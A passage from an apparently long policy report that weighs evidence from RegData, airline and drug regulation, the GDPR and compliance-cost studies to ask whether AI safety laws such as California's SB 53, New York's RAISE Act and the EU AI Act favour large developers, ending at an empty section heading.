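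Gutiérrez and Philippon tested several explanations for why the link between profits and the entry of new firms weakened. They found that regulation and lobbying accounted for the change, while new technology didn't and economies of scale had barely changed. Swings in regulation also became larger at about the time the link weakened.

They then compared companies with fewer than 500 employees to larger ones in the same industry, using narrower industry categories than Goldschlag and Tabarrok. They too found no significant effect for all companies together, but more regulation was associated with slower growth in the number of small companies relative to large ones. They estimated the difference at 2.5 percent a year when regulation doubles. That looks a little high, because doubling raises the natural logarithm in their equation by only 0.69, which gives about 1.8 percent.

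Data on profits support the same conclusion. Up to 2000, established companies' profit margins barely changed after a large increase in their industry's regulation. In recent years, margins rose by about 4 percentage points after such an increase, compared with an average margin of about 13 percent. This is consistent with large companies having learned to shape the rules, but the evidence comes from only one or two industries a year.

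Lobbying was associated with slower growth among small companies too. Large companies might have been lobbying to protect themselves from bad rules, so Gutiérrez and Philippon looked at lobbying that followed a rise in the industry's cash flow, and the pattern remained. But the result weakens when they account for lasting differences between industries.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because regulation may explain little of the national decline in startups and still favour large companies within an industry. In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards used nearly fifty years of RegData and also found that small firms cope worse when regulation grows. They published through the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. The evidence that regulation favours large companies is reasonable, though nearly all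 of it comes from one database.

That database has serious limits. *Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, points out that the database counts a rule about hanging up a poster the same as one that costs power plants billions of dollars. RegData's main index leaves out state laws, which include most of the AI laws passed in the United States so far. It also doesn't distinguish rules that keep competitors out from rules that make products safer.

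### Entry controls and safety rules

Airlines show why the distinction between economic and safety regulation matters. Congress ended control over routes and fares in 1978, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to certify aircraft and supervise how airlines operated. All 47 new airlines entered under those safety rules. Borenstein and Rose found little evidence that economic and safety regulation affected each other much, and safety did not decline after 1978.

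Entry controls let officials decide whether a market needs another company, while safety rules let them decide whether a product or a way of working is too dangerous. Goldschlag and Tabarrok suggest that safety rules can even help newcomers, because customers may be more willing to try an unfamiliar restaurant if they trust the health inspector.

But safety rules can also keep companies out of a market when proving safety is expensive. Airlines bought aircraft that the manufacturers had already paid to certify, and Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. Huge development costs would probably have limited the number of manufacturers anyway. A frontier AI developer is like Boeing, and a start-up that builds on someone else's approved model is like an airline. Requiring approval to release a model could therefore make it harder to become a frontier developer while leaving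 the market for applications open.

The policies in dispute resemble different parts of this history:

| AI proposal | What kind of rule it is | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | Safety rule with no approval before release | Parts of the FAA's supervision of airlines |
| Release approval | Safety rule that delays entry until the company has proved its case | Drug approval after 1962; aircraft certification |
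| Tests for open-weight models | Safety rule, which may be costly for a developer that gives its model away | Drug approval |
| Ban on open-weight models | Removes a cheap alternative, whatever the reason for the ban | The CAB's refusal of discount fares |
| Federal law that overrides state laws | Either kind, depending on its terms | Airlines within California and Texas, which escaped the CAB |
| Antitrust exemption | Permission for competitors to coordinate | Railroads' joint rate-setting, which Congress curtailed in 1976 and 1980 |
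| Public ownership | Direct state control | The state-owned airlines that dominated most other countries |
| No new rules | Leaves the outcome to competition and merger law | Airlines after 1978, though they began with protected incumbents |

The CAB's most damaging power was rejecting an airline because the market already had enough of them. None of these proposals would give officials that power over AI developers, so comparing a law like California's SB 53 to the CAB is unfair. A release-approval law would be more like the CAB if it let officials refuse a model on vague grounds such as the public interest, a phrase the CAB read as a reason to protect existing airlines.

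The table has no equivalent of the radio limit. Such a rule might cap the share of AI compute that one company could own, or stop cloud companies from buying stakes in the developers that rent from them. It would address market concentration directly, while safety rules affect it only as a side effect. It could also prevent a company from growing large enough to build a better model.

### How far the cases can be trusted

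These industries are not a random sample. They are famous because something dramatic happened to them, and economists know most about those whose regulators kept good records. Borenstein and Rose say they concentrated on the United States partly because the government had published unusually detailed data on each airline. Most of the cases come from transport and communications. An industry where regulation changed but market shares did not would be less likely to attract a study.

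The timing of deregulation also wasn't random. Congress deregulated railroads when many were failing, and failing companies often merge with or without deregulation. Fuel prices, jet aircraft and the internet all changed the airline industry during the same decades. With so few cases, several explanations fit equally well. Trucking opened up to new competitors after 1980 and railroads did not, possibly because of the cost of entry, the way Congress wrote each law, or the financial state of the companies.

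Deregulating an industry also differs from never having regulated it. When deregulation began in 1978, the largest airlines had been protected for forty years and already had aircraft, airport gates and well-known names. AI developers have had no such protection. The airline record can show what happens when a government stops protecting incumbents, but it is weaker evidence about a market where incumbents were never protected.

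The evidence is thinner still for release approval, the most demanding of the proposed safety rules. Thomas's study of drug companies is the only one here that isolates the effect of mandatory approval on small and large firms. Those companies each tested many separate products, whereas an AI developer may have a single model that it updates every few months. An approval process that took years, as it often does for medicines, would affect an AI developer like this very differently from one that took 30 days.

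## Did Europe's data protection law favour large firms?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison for AI regulation than airline or medicine regulation, because it governs a digital technology that companies in almost every industry use. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Economists could measure its effects unusually well because everyone faced the same deadline and websites leave public traces of the companies they work with.

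### What the law requires

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including an email address or a computer's IP address. A company needs a legal basis for using this data, which for websites usually means the visitor's consent, and it may use only the data its purpose requires. It must also keep records of what it does with the data, report breaches, and correct or delete a person's data on request. These duties apply to companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of affected firms at more than 20 million. It also points out that the law requires "appropriate" security measures without specifying them, so each firm has to work out what compliance means.

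Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Before 2018 the maximum was between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country. The €20 million maximum applies to any company with revenue below €500 million, so in theory a company with revenue of €50 million could be fined 40 percent of it, while Google could be fined no more than 4 percent. In practice regulators have fined small companies far less. For example, the French newspaper site lefigaro.fr was fined €50,000 in 2021.

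A website must also make sure that any outside company it gives data to complies with the law, and users can sue the website over that company's violations (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*). This had a large effect on competition.

### What happened to websites' vendors

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or show videos. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied more than 27,000 sites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Between late May and early December 2018, they opened each homepage up to 14 times, through a connection that made them look like a visitor from France, and recorded which vendors the page contacted.

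Just before the deadline, the average site used 14.5 vendors. A week after it, the average was about 15 percent lower, with three-quarters of the drop coming within days. Advertising vendors lost the largest share of their links to websites, about 24 percent.

Small vendors lost proportionally more than large ones, so concentration rose. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for all vendors went up by 17 percent in a week. These are the figures for the whole market and its four largest categories (the set of sites varies slightly between dates):

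| Vendors | Index before the deadline | One week after | Early December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

The index of 171 is low partly because it treats each of Google's products as a separate vendor. Together they accounted for 28.8 percent of all links between sites and vendors before the deadline and 31.9 percent a week later. If Google is counted as one company, it contributes about 830 points before (28.8²) and about 1,020 after (31.9²), so the increase is nearly 190 points instead of 25. When Johnson and colleagues left out Google and Facebook, the index fell slightly, from 46 to 43.

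The share of sites that used Google's advertising platform fell from 62.8 to 57.2 percent, but Google's rivals lost more. When sites that had used both Google's platform and a competing advertising vendor dropped one of them, they kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

Peukert and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 110,000 websites, which they followed from a year before the deadline to six months after it. Google lost less than other vendors and gained share in advertising and analytics. Less popular websites reduced their use of vendors the most. Even sites that the law doesn't cover, because they are outside the EU and have no European audience, used fewer vendors.

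### Why sites dropped the smaller vendors

The GDPR made every vendor a legal risk for websites, and a website that has to limit its risks first drops the vendors it needs least. This can favour Google, although nothing in the law requires websites to prefer it.

Suppose a website earns €10,000 a year through a large advertising vendor and €1,000 through a small one, and checking whether a vendor complies with the law costs €2,000. The website will check the large vendor and drop the small one, even if the small one handles data more carefully. The large vendor may also look safer, because it has lawyers and a regulator would probably pursue it before its customers.

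Visitors might have caused the same result if they were more willing to consent when they recognised a vendor's name. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing sites that used consent or cookie-notice software with sites that did not, and the index rose by 25 points in both groups. Few sites showed visitors a list of vendors. Small vendors also did not go out of business in large numbers, so the websites' own choices explain most of the change.

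The data can't show why the websites chose as they did. Google's products may have been better, in which case anything that made sites cut back, such as a recession, might also have helped Google. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives a more specific reason to expect large platforms to gain: the law favours companies that deal directly with consumers over advertising firms that don't.

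### Did the effects last?

By early December 2018, the average site used as many vendors as before the deadline, and overall concentration had returned to its old level. The main exception was advertising, which had 6 percent fewer links to vendors and a concentration index 6 percent higher than before. Only a third of all the broken vendor links came back, and most of the growth came from sites adding vendors they had not used in May.

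Weak enforcement is a plausible reason for the rebound. Regulators criticised the industry's practices but fined no company in it over cookies until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Sites in countries with less strict regulators restored their vendors sooner, according to *Balancing act*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR by Samuel Goldberg, one of the three economists behind the vendor study. Vendor use fell and concentration rose again around the industry's adoption of a new consent system in 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in 2021.

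This suggests that a strictly enforced law would have raised concentration for longer. But the evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker than the evidence for an effect in the first week. Vendor use had been growing by about 6 percent a year before the law, and Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected websites to use as a comparison. A 2026 review of web tracking, *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, concludes that the GDPR left the overall structure of the tracking industry largely unchanged and may have increased its concentration.

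### Did a third of apps disappear because of the GDPR?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47 percent.

The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3 percent of use, so few people would have missed them. The drop in new apps matters more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, and total use of new apps fell by about as much as their number. This suggests that developers could not predict which apps would succeed, because otherwise a law that raised their costs would mainly have stopped the failures. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually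 fall by about a third.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google had caused much of the decline. In December 2017, Google announced that apps must support newer versions of Android, and it began removing outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect, which looks more like a purge than separate decisions by thousands of developers. Apple's store had no comparable drop.

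In the year after the GDPR deadline, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent of those from Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same numbers. Their best evidence is a survey of 650 German developers, in which one in seven had withdrawn an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

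The finding about new apps is stronger than the one about exits, because new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. Neither finding measures concentration directly, because the study counts apps and a large company can own many of them.

### Did investors avoid European start-ups?

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States between January 2014 and April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), monthly venture deals in the EU fell by 26 percent relative to the United States after the law took effect, and by 30 percent for companies up to three years old. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six. The published article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*,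 reports much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its enforcement in 2018.

Comparisons like this can exaggerate a loss if investors move their money from one place to the other. If the EU and the United States each had 100 deals and ten moved from the EU to the United States, the EU would have 90 and the United States 110. The EU would have lost 10 percent of its deals but fallen 18 percent relative to the United States. However, the economists found a similar result when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, so this is less likely to explain most of the fall.

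A follow-up study by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, suggests that uncertainty was an important part of the problem. It found that EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21 percent, while deals led by European investors fell by about 13 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor. If compliance costs alone had made European start-ups less profitable, investors from both places should have reacted similarly. Americans had more trouble judging an unfamiliar law from a distance, so they relied on partners who knew it better.

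### How much did compliance cost?

Demirer and colleagues examined seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26 percent less data than similar American firms and used 15 percent less computing power. The economists estimated from these changes that the law had, in effect, made data 22 percent more expensive. The increase was 28 percent for software firms and 15 percent for manufacturers, and it was smaller for larger firms.

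Data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by just 0.1 percent in manufacturing and 0.6 percent in software. This is the best evidence that the law's burden was modest for the average firm. But the estimate leaves out multinational companies and costs that don't grow with output, such as hiring a data protection officer. Those fixed costs are a bigger burden for small firms than for large ones.

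*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Frey and Presidente (2024) found that the GDPR cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms suffered most. Goldberg reports that larger websites also found it easier to obtain visitors' consent. By contrast, Zhuo and colleagues (2021), whom Demirer and colleagues cite, found no short-run change in how internet networks connect to each other, although a privacy law would have little reason to affect those connections.

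None of these figures measures the value of privacy. Peukert and colleagues found a sustained fall in third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies follow people between websites. Fewer companies tracked each visitor, but Google did a larger share of the remaining tracking. A law can therefore protect people from data collection and still leave the collected data with fewer companies.

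### Which AI rules would work the same way?

California's SB 53 and similar laws apply to a handful of frontier developers. A hospital that buys a chatbot has no duties under such a law and isn't responsible for the developer's safety plan, so it has no legal reason to drop a small supplier. The GDPR studies are therefore weak evidence against frontier safety laws. If anything, a customer worried about regulation might prefer a supplier too small for the law to cover.

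Duties on everyone who deploys a high-risk system are much closer to the GDPR. The EU's AI Act imposes such duties, for example on employers that use AI to screen job applicants. An employer that might be liable for a biased system will ask its supplier for test results and a promise to cover any losses. A large supplier can provide both, while a start-up may lack both the staff to run the tests and the money to make its promise credible. Rules that make a business liable for mistakes in the AI tools it buys would have a similar effect.

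The change would probably show up first among companies that build applications. Many of them rent their models from the same few developers, so an employer who replaces a start-up's product with Microsoft's may still be using an OpenAI model. The market for applications would become more concentrated, possibly with little change in the market for models.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends no personal data to an outside vendor, which makes it easier to comply with the GDPR. But under a law about high-risk AI, the same company may have no vendor to ask for test results and so have to test the model itself.

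Legislators can weaken the preference for large suppliers. If customers could meet their legal duty by choosing any product that had passed a recognised test, a start-up that had passed would be as safe a choice as Google. The start-up would still have to pay for the test, but only once, instead of satisfying each customer separately. Regulators could also explain the rules earlier. European regulators did not clarify which foreign websites the GDPR covered until November 2018, six months after the deadline, when most sites had already chosen which vendors to drop.

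## Who bears compliance costs, and do exemptions for small developers work?

A start-up pays about as much as Google does for a recognised safety test. If the test and its paperwork cost $2 million a year, they would take 40% of the profit of a company with $50 million in annual revenue and a 10% profit margin.

Legislators can remove this burden with a threshold, a level of revenue, training cost or compute above which a law's duties apply. Here is the same $2 million cost with and without an exemption for companies that earn less than $500 million:

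| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4% of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million | 0.4% | Nothing |
| $501 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The exemption relieves the smallest companies of compliance costs but leaves the heaviest burden, relative to size, on companies that have just crossed the threshold. Their proportional burden is a hundred times that of a $50 billion company, and they may be the companies closest to competing with the leaders.

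### What American firms spend on compliance

The best evidence that real compliance costs follow this pattern comes from *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023). They judged which of 19,636 work tasks in a government database involved complying with regulation, then used a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces to measure how much firms paid the people who did those tasks between 2002 and 2014.

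NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation* (2023) found that the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance by its narrowest definition, and 3.33 percent by a broad one that includes tax paperwork. Some firms spent almost nothing and others more than 10 percent.

Compliance costs as a share of wages peaked at firms with about 500 employees, where they were 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. The largest firms' share was therefore about 25 percent above the smallest firms' (1.47 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.25). This conflicts with the claim that regulation always falls hardest on the smallest businesses.

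Trebbi and colleagues tested whether fixed costs, tiered rules and enforcement explain how the compliance burden varies with firm size. Fixed costs help explain why the burden falls once a firm has more than 500 employees. A large firm can hire specialists to handle compliance for everyone, and specialists' share of that work almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000.

The burden rises up to that point because tiered rules exempt small firms or require less of them, and a growing firm loses its exemptions one after another.

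The remaining possible explanation was weak enforcement. If inspectors rarely visit small firms, those firms might spend little on compliance because they ignore the rules. To test this, Trebbi and colleagues recorded when twelve federal agencies changed their requirements and when they hired more regulatory staff. Some compliance tasks grew mainly after new requirements and others mainly after new hiring, so they could split each firm's compliance spending into a part linked to requirements and a part linked to enforcement. The enforcement part was about the same at firms of every size. The requirements part accounted for 97 percent of the gap between the smallest and the mid-sized firms.

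So small American firms pay less mostly because the law requires less of them. That is good evidence that exemptions can work, but the study leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which matters for newcomers. It also can't count firms that never opened because of that cost. The study omits spending on outside lawyers and accountants too, whom small firms probably use more. This omission is less serious, because surveys put outside advisers at 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing.

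### Firms that stay below a threshold

An exemption for small firms gives them a reason to stay small. Once a French firm has 50 employees, it must create a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report details of its staff to the Labour Ministry. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a bulge of French firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. The United States had no such bulge.

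Firm sizes normally follow a smooth curve, with many small firms and steadily fewer large ones. Garicano and colleagues used the break in this curve in French data from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the duties cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

Small firms gained from the exemption because larger firms hired fewer people, which pushed wages down, and small firms paid the lower wages without taking on the duties. In a version of the model where wages adjust freely, small firms' profits rose by about 7 percent, while total wages and large firms' profits fell by more than 1 percent. The exemption also kept some of the most productive companies smaller than they would otherwise have been. The estimated loss was 1.3 percent of GDP with flexible wages and 3.4 percent with wages as rigid as France's.

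An AI developer close to a $500 million revenue threshold faces a similar choice. Suppose it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit and crossing the threshold costs $2 million a year. It needs $10 million of extra revenue to cover that cost, so staying below the threshold is more profitable only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $510 million. A developer whose revenue grows 50% a year would pass through that range in about two weeks.

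Frontier AI developers are therefore unlikely to bunch just below the threshold, as French firms did, unless the duties become much more expensive. The French cost also rose with every worker a firm hired, whereas most duties in AI safety laws cost about the same however much the developer sells. A fixed cost can discourage a firm from crossing the threshold, but it gives a firm that has already crossed no reason to stay smaller.

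Disclosure rules can still be expensive. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates what disclosure and governance rules cost companies listed on the stock market, based on how American firms behaved around regulatory thresholds. The estimated total for the median company was 4.1 percent of its market value. But rising regulatory costs explained only a small part of the decline in the number of listed companies.

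### Which developers do the AI laws cover?

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt at a state law for frontier models. It would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training, install a way to shut the model down and submit to outside audits. It also would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, stressing that regulation needed a basis in evidence and had to evolve with the technology. The laws that followed dropped the ban on release and relied mostly on disclosure:

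| Law | Who has the full duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Safety protocol, shutdown mechanism, audits, no release of unreasonably dangerous models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days |
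| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours, registration and a fee |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Nearly the same | Much the same, with a yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |

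The 10²⁶ figure refers to the total number of calculations used in training. Under SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so a small laboratory controlled by a large company can't use the exemption. A start-up in which a cloud company holds only a minority stake usually can, because the law defines an affiliate by control.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some releases (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments she signed in March 2026 define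 large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of by compute, so fewer developers have the full duties. The amendments also cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Otherwise, the three state laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

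The EU's duties start at a much lower threshold. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under the three state laws, but in the EU it would have the full duties for the most capable models.

The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI mostly lighten small companies' duties instead of removing them. Small companies can use simplified documentation, and their maximum fine for breaking most of these rules is €15 million or 3 percent of revenue, whichever is *lower*. A company with €50 million in revenue could therefore be fined at most €1.5 million, while under the EU's data protection law it could in theory be fined €20 million.

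Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties and extended several of these concessions to companies with up to 750 employees. The extension fits the American evidence well, since a firm with 500 employees is too large for most exemptions and too small to spread compliance costs widely.

### How large are the costs for a developer?

Official estimates cover the government's costs more fully than developers' costs. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) estimates that the state's justice department will spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. A developer that needed a team of the same size to comply would spend close to the $2 million in the example above, or 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

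New compliance costs can also be compared with what firms already spend. Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue pays $200 million in wages. At the shares of wages that Trebbi and colleagues found, it would spend between $2.7 million and $6.7 million a year complying with all regulation. An extra $2 million would be a large increase in its compliance budget, but less than a tenth of 1 percent of the cost of training a frontier model if training costs $3 billion.

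The largest developers probably pay less than that, because they already did much of what the law requires. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes this point and concludes that the law levels the playing field. That is fair if the alternative is a rival that saves money by skipping safety work. But a new competitor that crosses the threshold may have to build a safety team and write its framework from nothing, so the added cost can be substantial for a newcomer and almost zero for the leaders. This favours incumbents, but the difference is small compared with the price of the computers.

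New York also charges large developers a fee to fund the state's oversight office. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires them to pay in "pro rata shares" but doesn't say what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers with combined revenue of $100 billion fund it. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $2 million if they split the cost equally, but $50,000 if they split it by revenue. The choice of formula could matter more to a smaller developer than most of the duties in the law.

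Registration opened in November 2026 and closes on 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will soon know which method the state has chosen.

Independent audits are likely to be the most expensive duty in the state laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois requirement begins in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Developers must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Nobody has paid for one of these audits yet, so any estimate of the price is a guess.

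*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells AI to customers who find it costly to switch. The company produces the documents that buyers and regulators can see, then does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. Independent audits change this because the company no longer controls all the evidence against it. The model's numbers are invented, but its logic suggests a reason to accept the expense of compliance, since the duties that cost small developers least, such as publishing a document, may also protect the public least.

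### Do these laws favour challengers?

Amodei's case for regulation depends on exemptions. In his August 2026 post, he wrote that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost, and cited them as examples of rules that give smaller competitors an advantage.

SB 53's exemption for developers that earn less than $500 million is, in practice, nearly as complete as Amodei says. Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must still report serious incidents and publish a short report with each new model. But the short report covers such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which a developer would normally publish anyway, and the fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers.

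The exemption for small developers is most generous to the companies that are furthest from competing with Anthropic. A start-up with a small model has no duties under SB 53, so the law can't hold it back. But a developer that earns $600 million has the same duties as one that earns $50 billion. If each spends $2 million on compliance, that is 0.33 percent of the smaller developer's revenue and 0.004 percent of the larger one's.

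Even the start-up gains little, because $2 million won't lead a company with $50 billion in revenue to raise its prices or do less research. SB 53 probably has almost no effect on market concentration. That is a good answer to the charge that the law entrenches the largest companies, but it doesn't support Amodei's stronger claim that such laws give challengers an advantage.

The claim fits SB 1047 less well. Its threshold depended on training cost, not revenue. A start-up that had raised $1 billion, spent $150 million on a model and sold nothing yet would have had to meet every duty, including the audits and the limits on release. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was ambivalent about the bill and objected to its lower threshold. This counts in the company's favour, but it is limited evidence of motive because none of these thresholds exempts a close competitor with large revenues.

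Some critics think the exemptions are too generous. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that small organisations can build models about as capable and risky as those of large developers. The argument has some force, since a company can raise billions of dollars from investors long before it earns $500 million from customers. But a large company could also make this argument because it wants its rivals to bear the same compliance costs. If safety is the aim, a threshold based on what a model can do would fit better than one based on revenue, but developers might not know whether the law covered them until they had trained the model.

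### Fine-tuners and open-weight developers

Many companies fine-tune someone else's model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning. Read alone, that rule could make a small company responsible for a frontier model because it spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning one.

But the definition of a frontier developer covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. Suppose a start-up takes an open-weight model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations and adds 10²⁴ of its own. That is one hundredth of the threshold, so on the most natural reading the start-up has no duties under the law. The wording leaves some room for argument, and a start-up might have to pay a lawyer to be sure. SB 1047 was more explicit, because it would have covered companies that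 spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model.

Under SB 53, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so an open-weight developer above the compute threshold must publish the same reports as a company that sells access. The $500 million revenue threshold helps many of these developers, since giving a model away brings in little money, but it doesn't help Meta, whose other businesses bring in far more than that.

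Reporting incidents is harder for open-weight developers because they can't see what happens on other people's computers, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse. The law eases this problem by starting the 15-day reporting deadline when the developer discovers the incident, and it doesn't require anyone to track every copy.

The EU exempts free, open-weight models from some of its documentation duties, unless they were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations or the EU otherwise classes them as posing systemic risk. A start-up that publishes a very capable model would lose the exemption just when its model became a serious alternative to paid ones. SB 53 would burden the start-up less, because the law's stricter duties depend on revenue, which free downloads don't increase.

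### Who ends up paying?

The company with the legal duty may not be the one that bears the cost. In the French case, workers lost more than the firms the rules covered. An AI developer could try to pass its costs on to customers, and an exempt start-up that rents the developer's model would then pay part of them.

The amounts are small for a large developer. A company with $5 billion in revenue would need to raise its prices by 0.04 percent to recover $2 million. A start-up that spends $5 million a year on the company's models would then pay $2,000 more. A developer with $500 million in revenue would need to raise its prices by 0.4 percent, which would be harder because customers could switch to a larger rival or an exempt one.

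A fixed cost also gives a company little reason to raise prices in the short run. The most profitable price depends on what customers will pay and what it costs to serve each of them, and an audit changes neither. The company's owners would pay for the audit at first. Prices would rise later if the cost led some developers to leave the market or never enter, since the remaining ones would face less competition. A cost of $2 million a year is unlikely to deter frontier developers, who spend far more on training.

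If a law required developers to check every user's identity, their costs would instead rise with each new customer, and they would probably pass much of the increase on. Duties on businesses that use AI are also more likely to affect small suppliers. European websites, for example, dropped smaller vendors after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect.

### When thresholds go out of date

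Compute gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years. A law whose threshold is based only on training operations would then cover companies that could not have afforded such a model when legislators wrote the law. Ball warned about this problem with thresholds set at today's frontier. His warning applies most directly to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, although the European Commission can change it without a new law.

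SB 53 partly protects small companies above the compute threshold, which have few duties beyond the short report and reports of serious incidents. Its revenue threshold can also become outdated. With inflation of 3 percent a year, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $370 million in today's money.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, advised the state to adapt its thresholds over time and, if necessary, replace the metrics behind them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature. This keeps officials from extending the law to small companies without the legislature's approval, but it also leaves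 an outdated threshold in place until lawmakers change it.

Legislators might also lower the threshold on purpose. SB 53 states in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". American airline regulators let small carriers grow under an exemption, then shut down the most successful one. An AI start-up that builds its business around an exemption has no guarantee that the exemption will last.

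So far the thresholds have not fallen. New York moved to a narrower definition of large developers in 2026, and Illinois adopted nearly the same one. But the duties on large developers grew within ten months, from California's published frameworks to New York's registration fee and Illinois's audits. New York's oversight office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Each new duty raises the cost of crossing the threshold, even if the threshold does not change.

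Legislators could soften that jump by phasing duties in. A developer might only have to publish a framework in its first year above $500 million in revenue, with an audit required two years later or once its revenue reached $2 billion. At $2 billion, a $2 million audit would cost 0.1 percent of revenue instead of 0.4 percent. The delay would leave some capable models unaudited for longer, which is a drawback if the danger depends on the model and not on the size of its developer.

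## Have AI companies captured the rules written for them?

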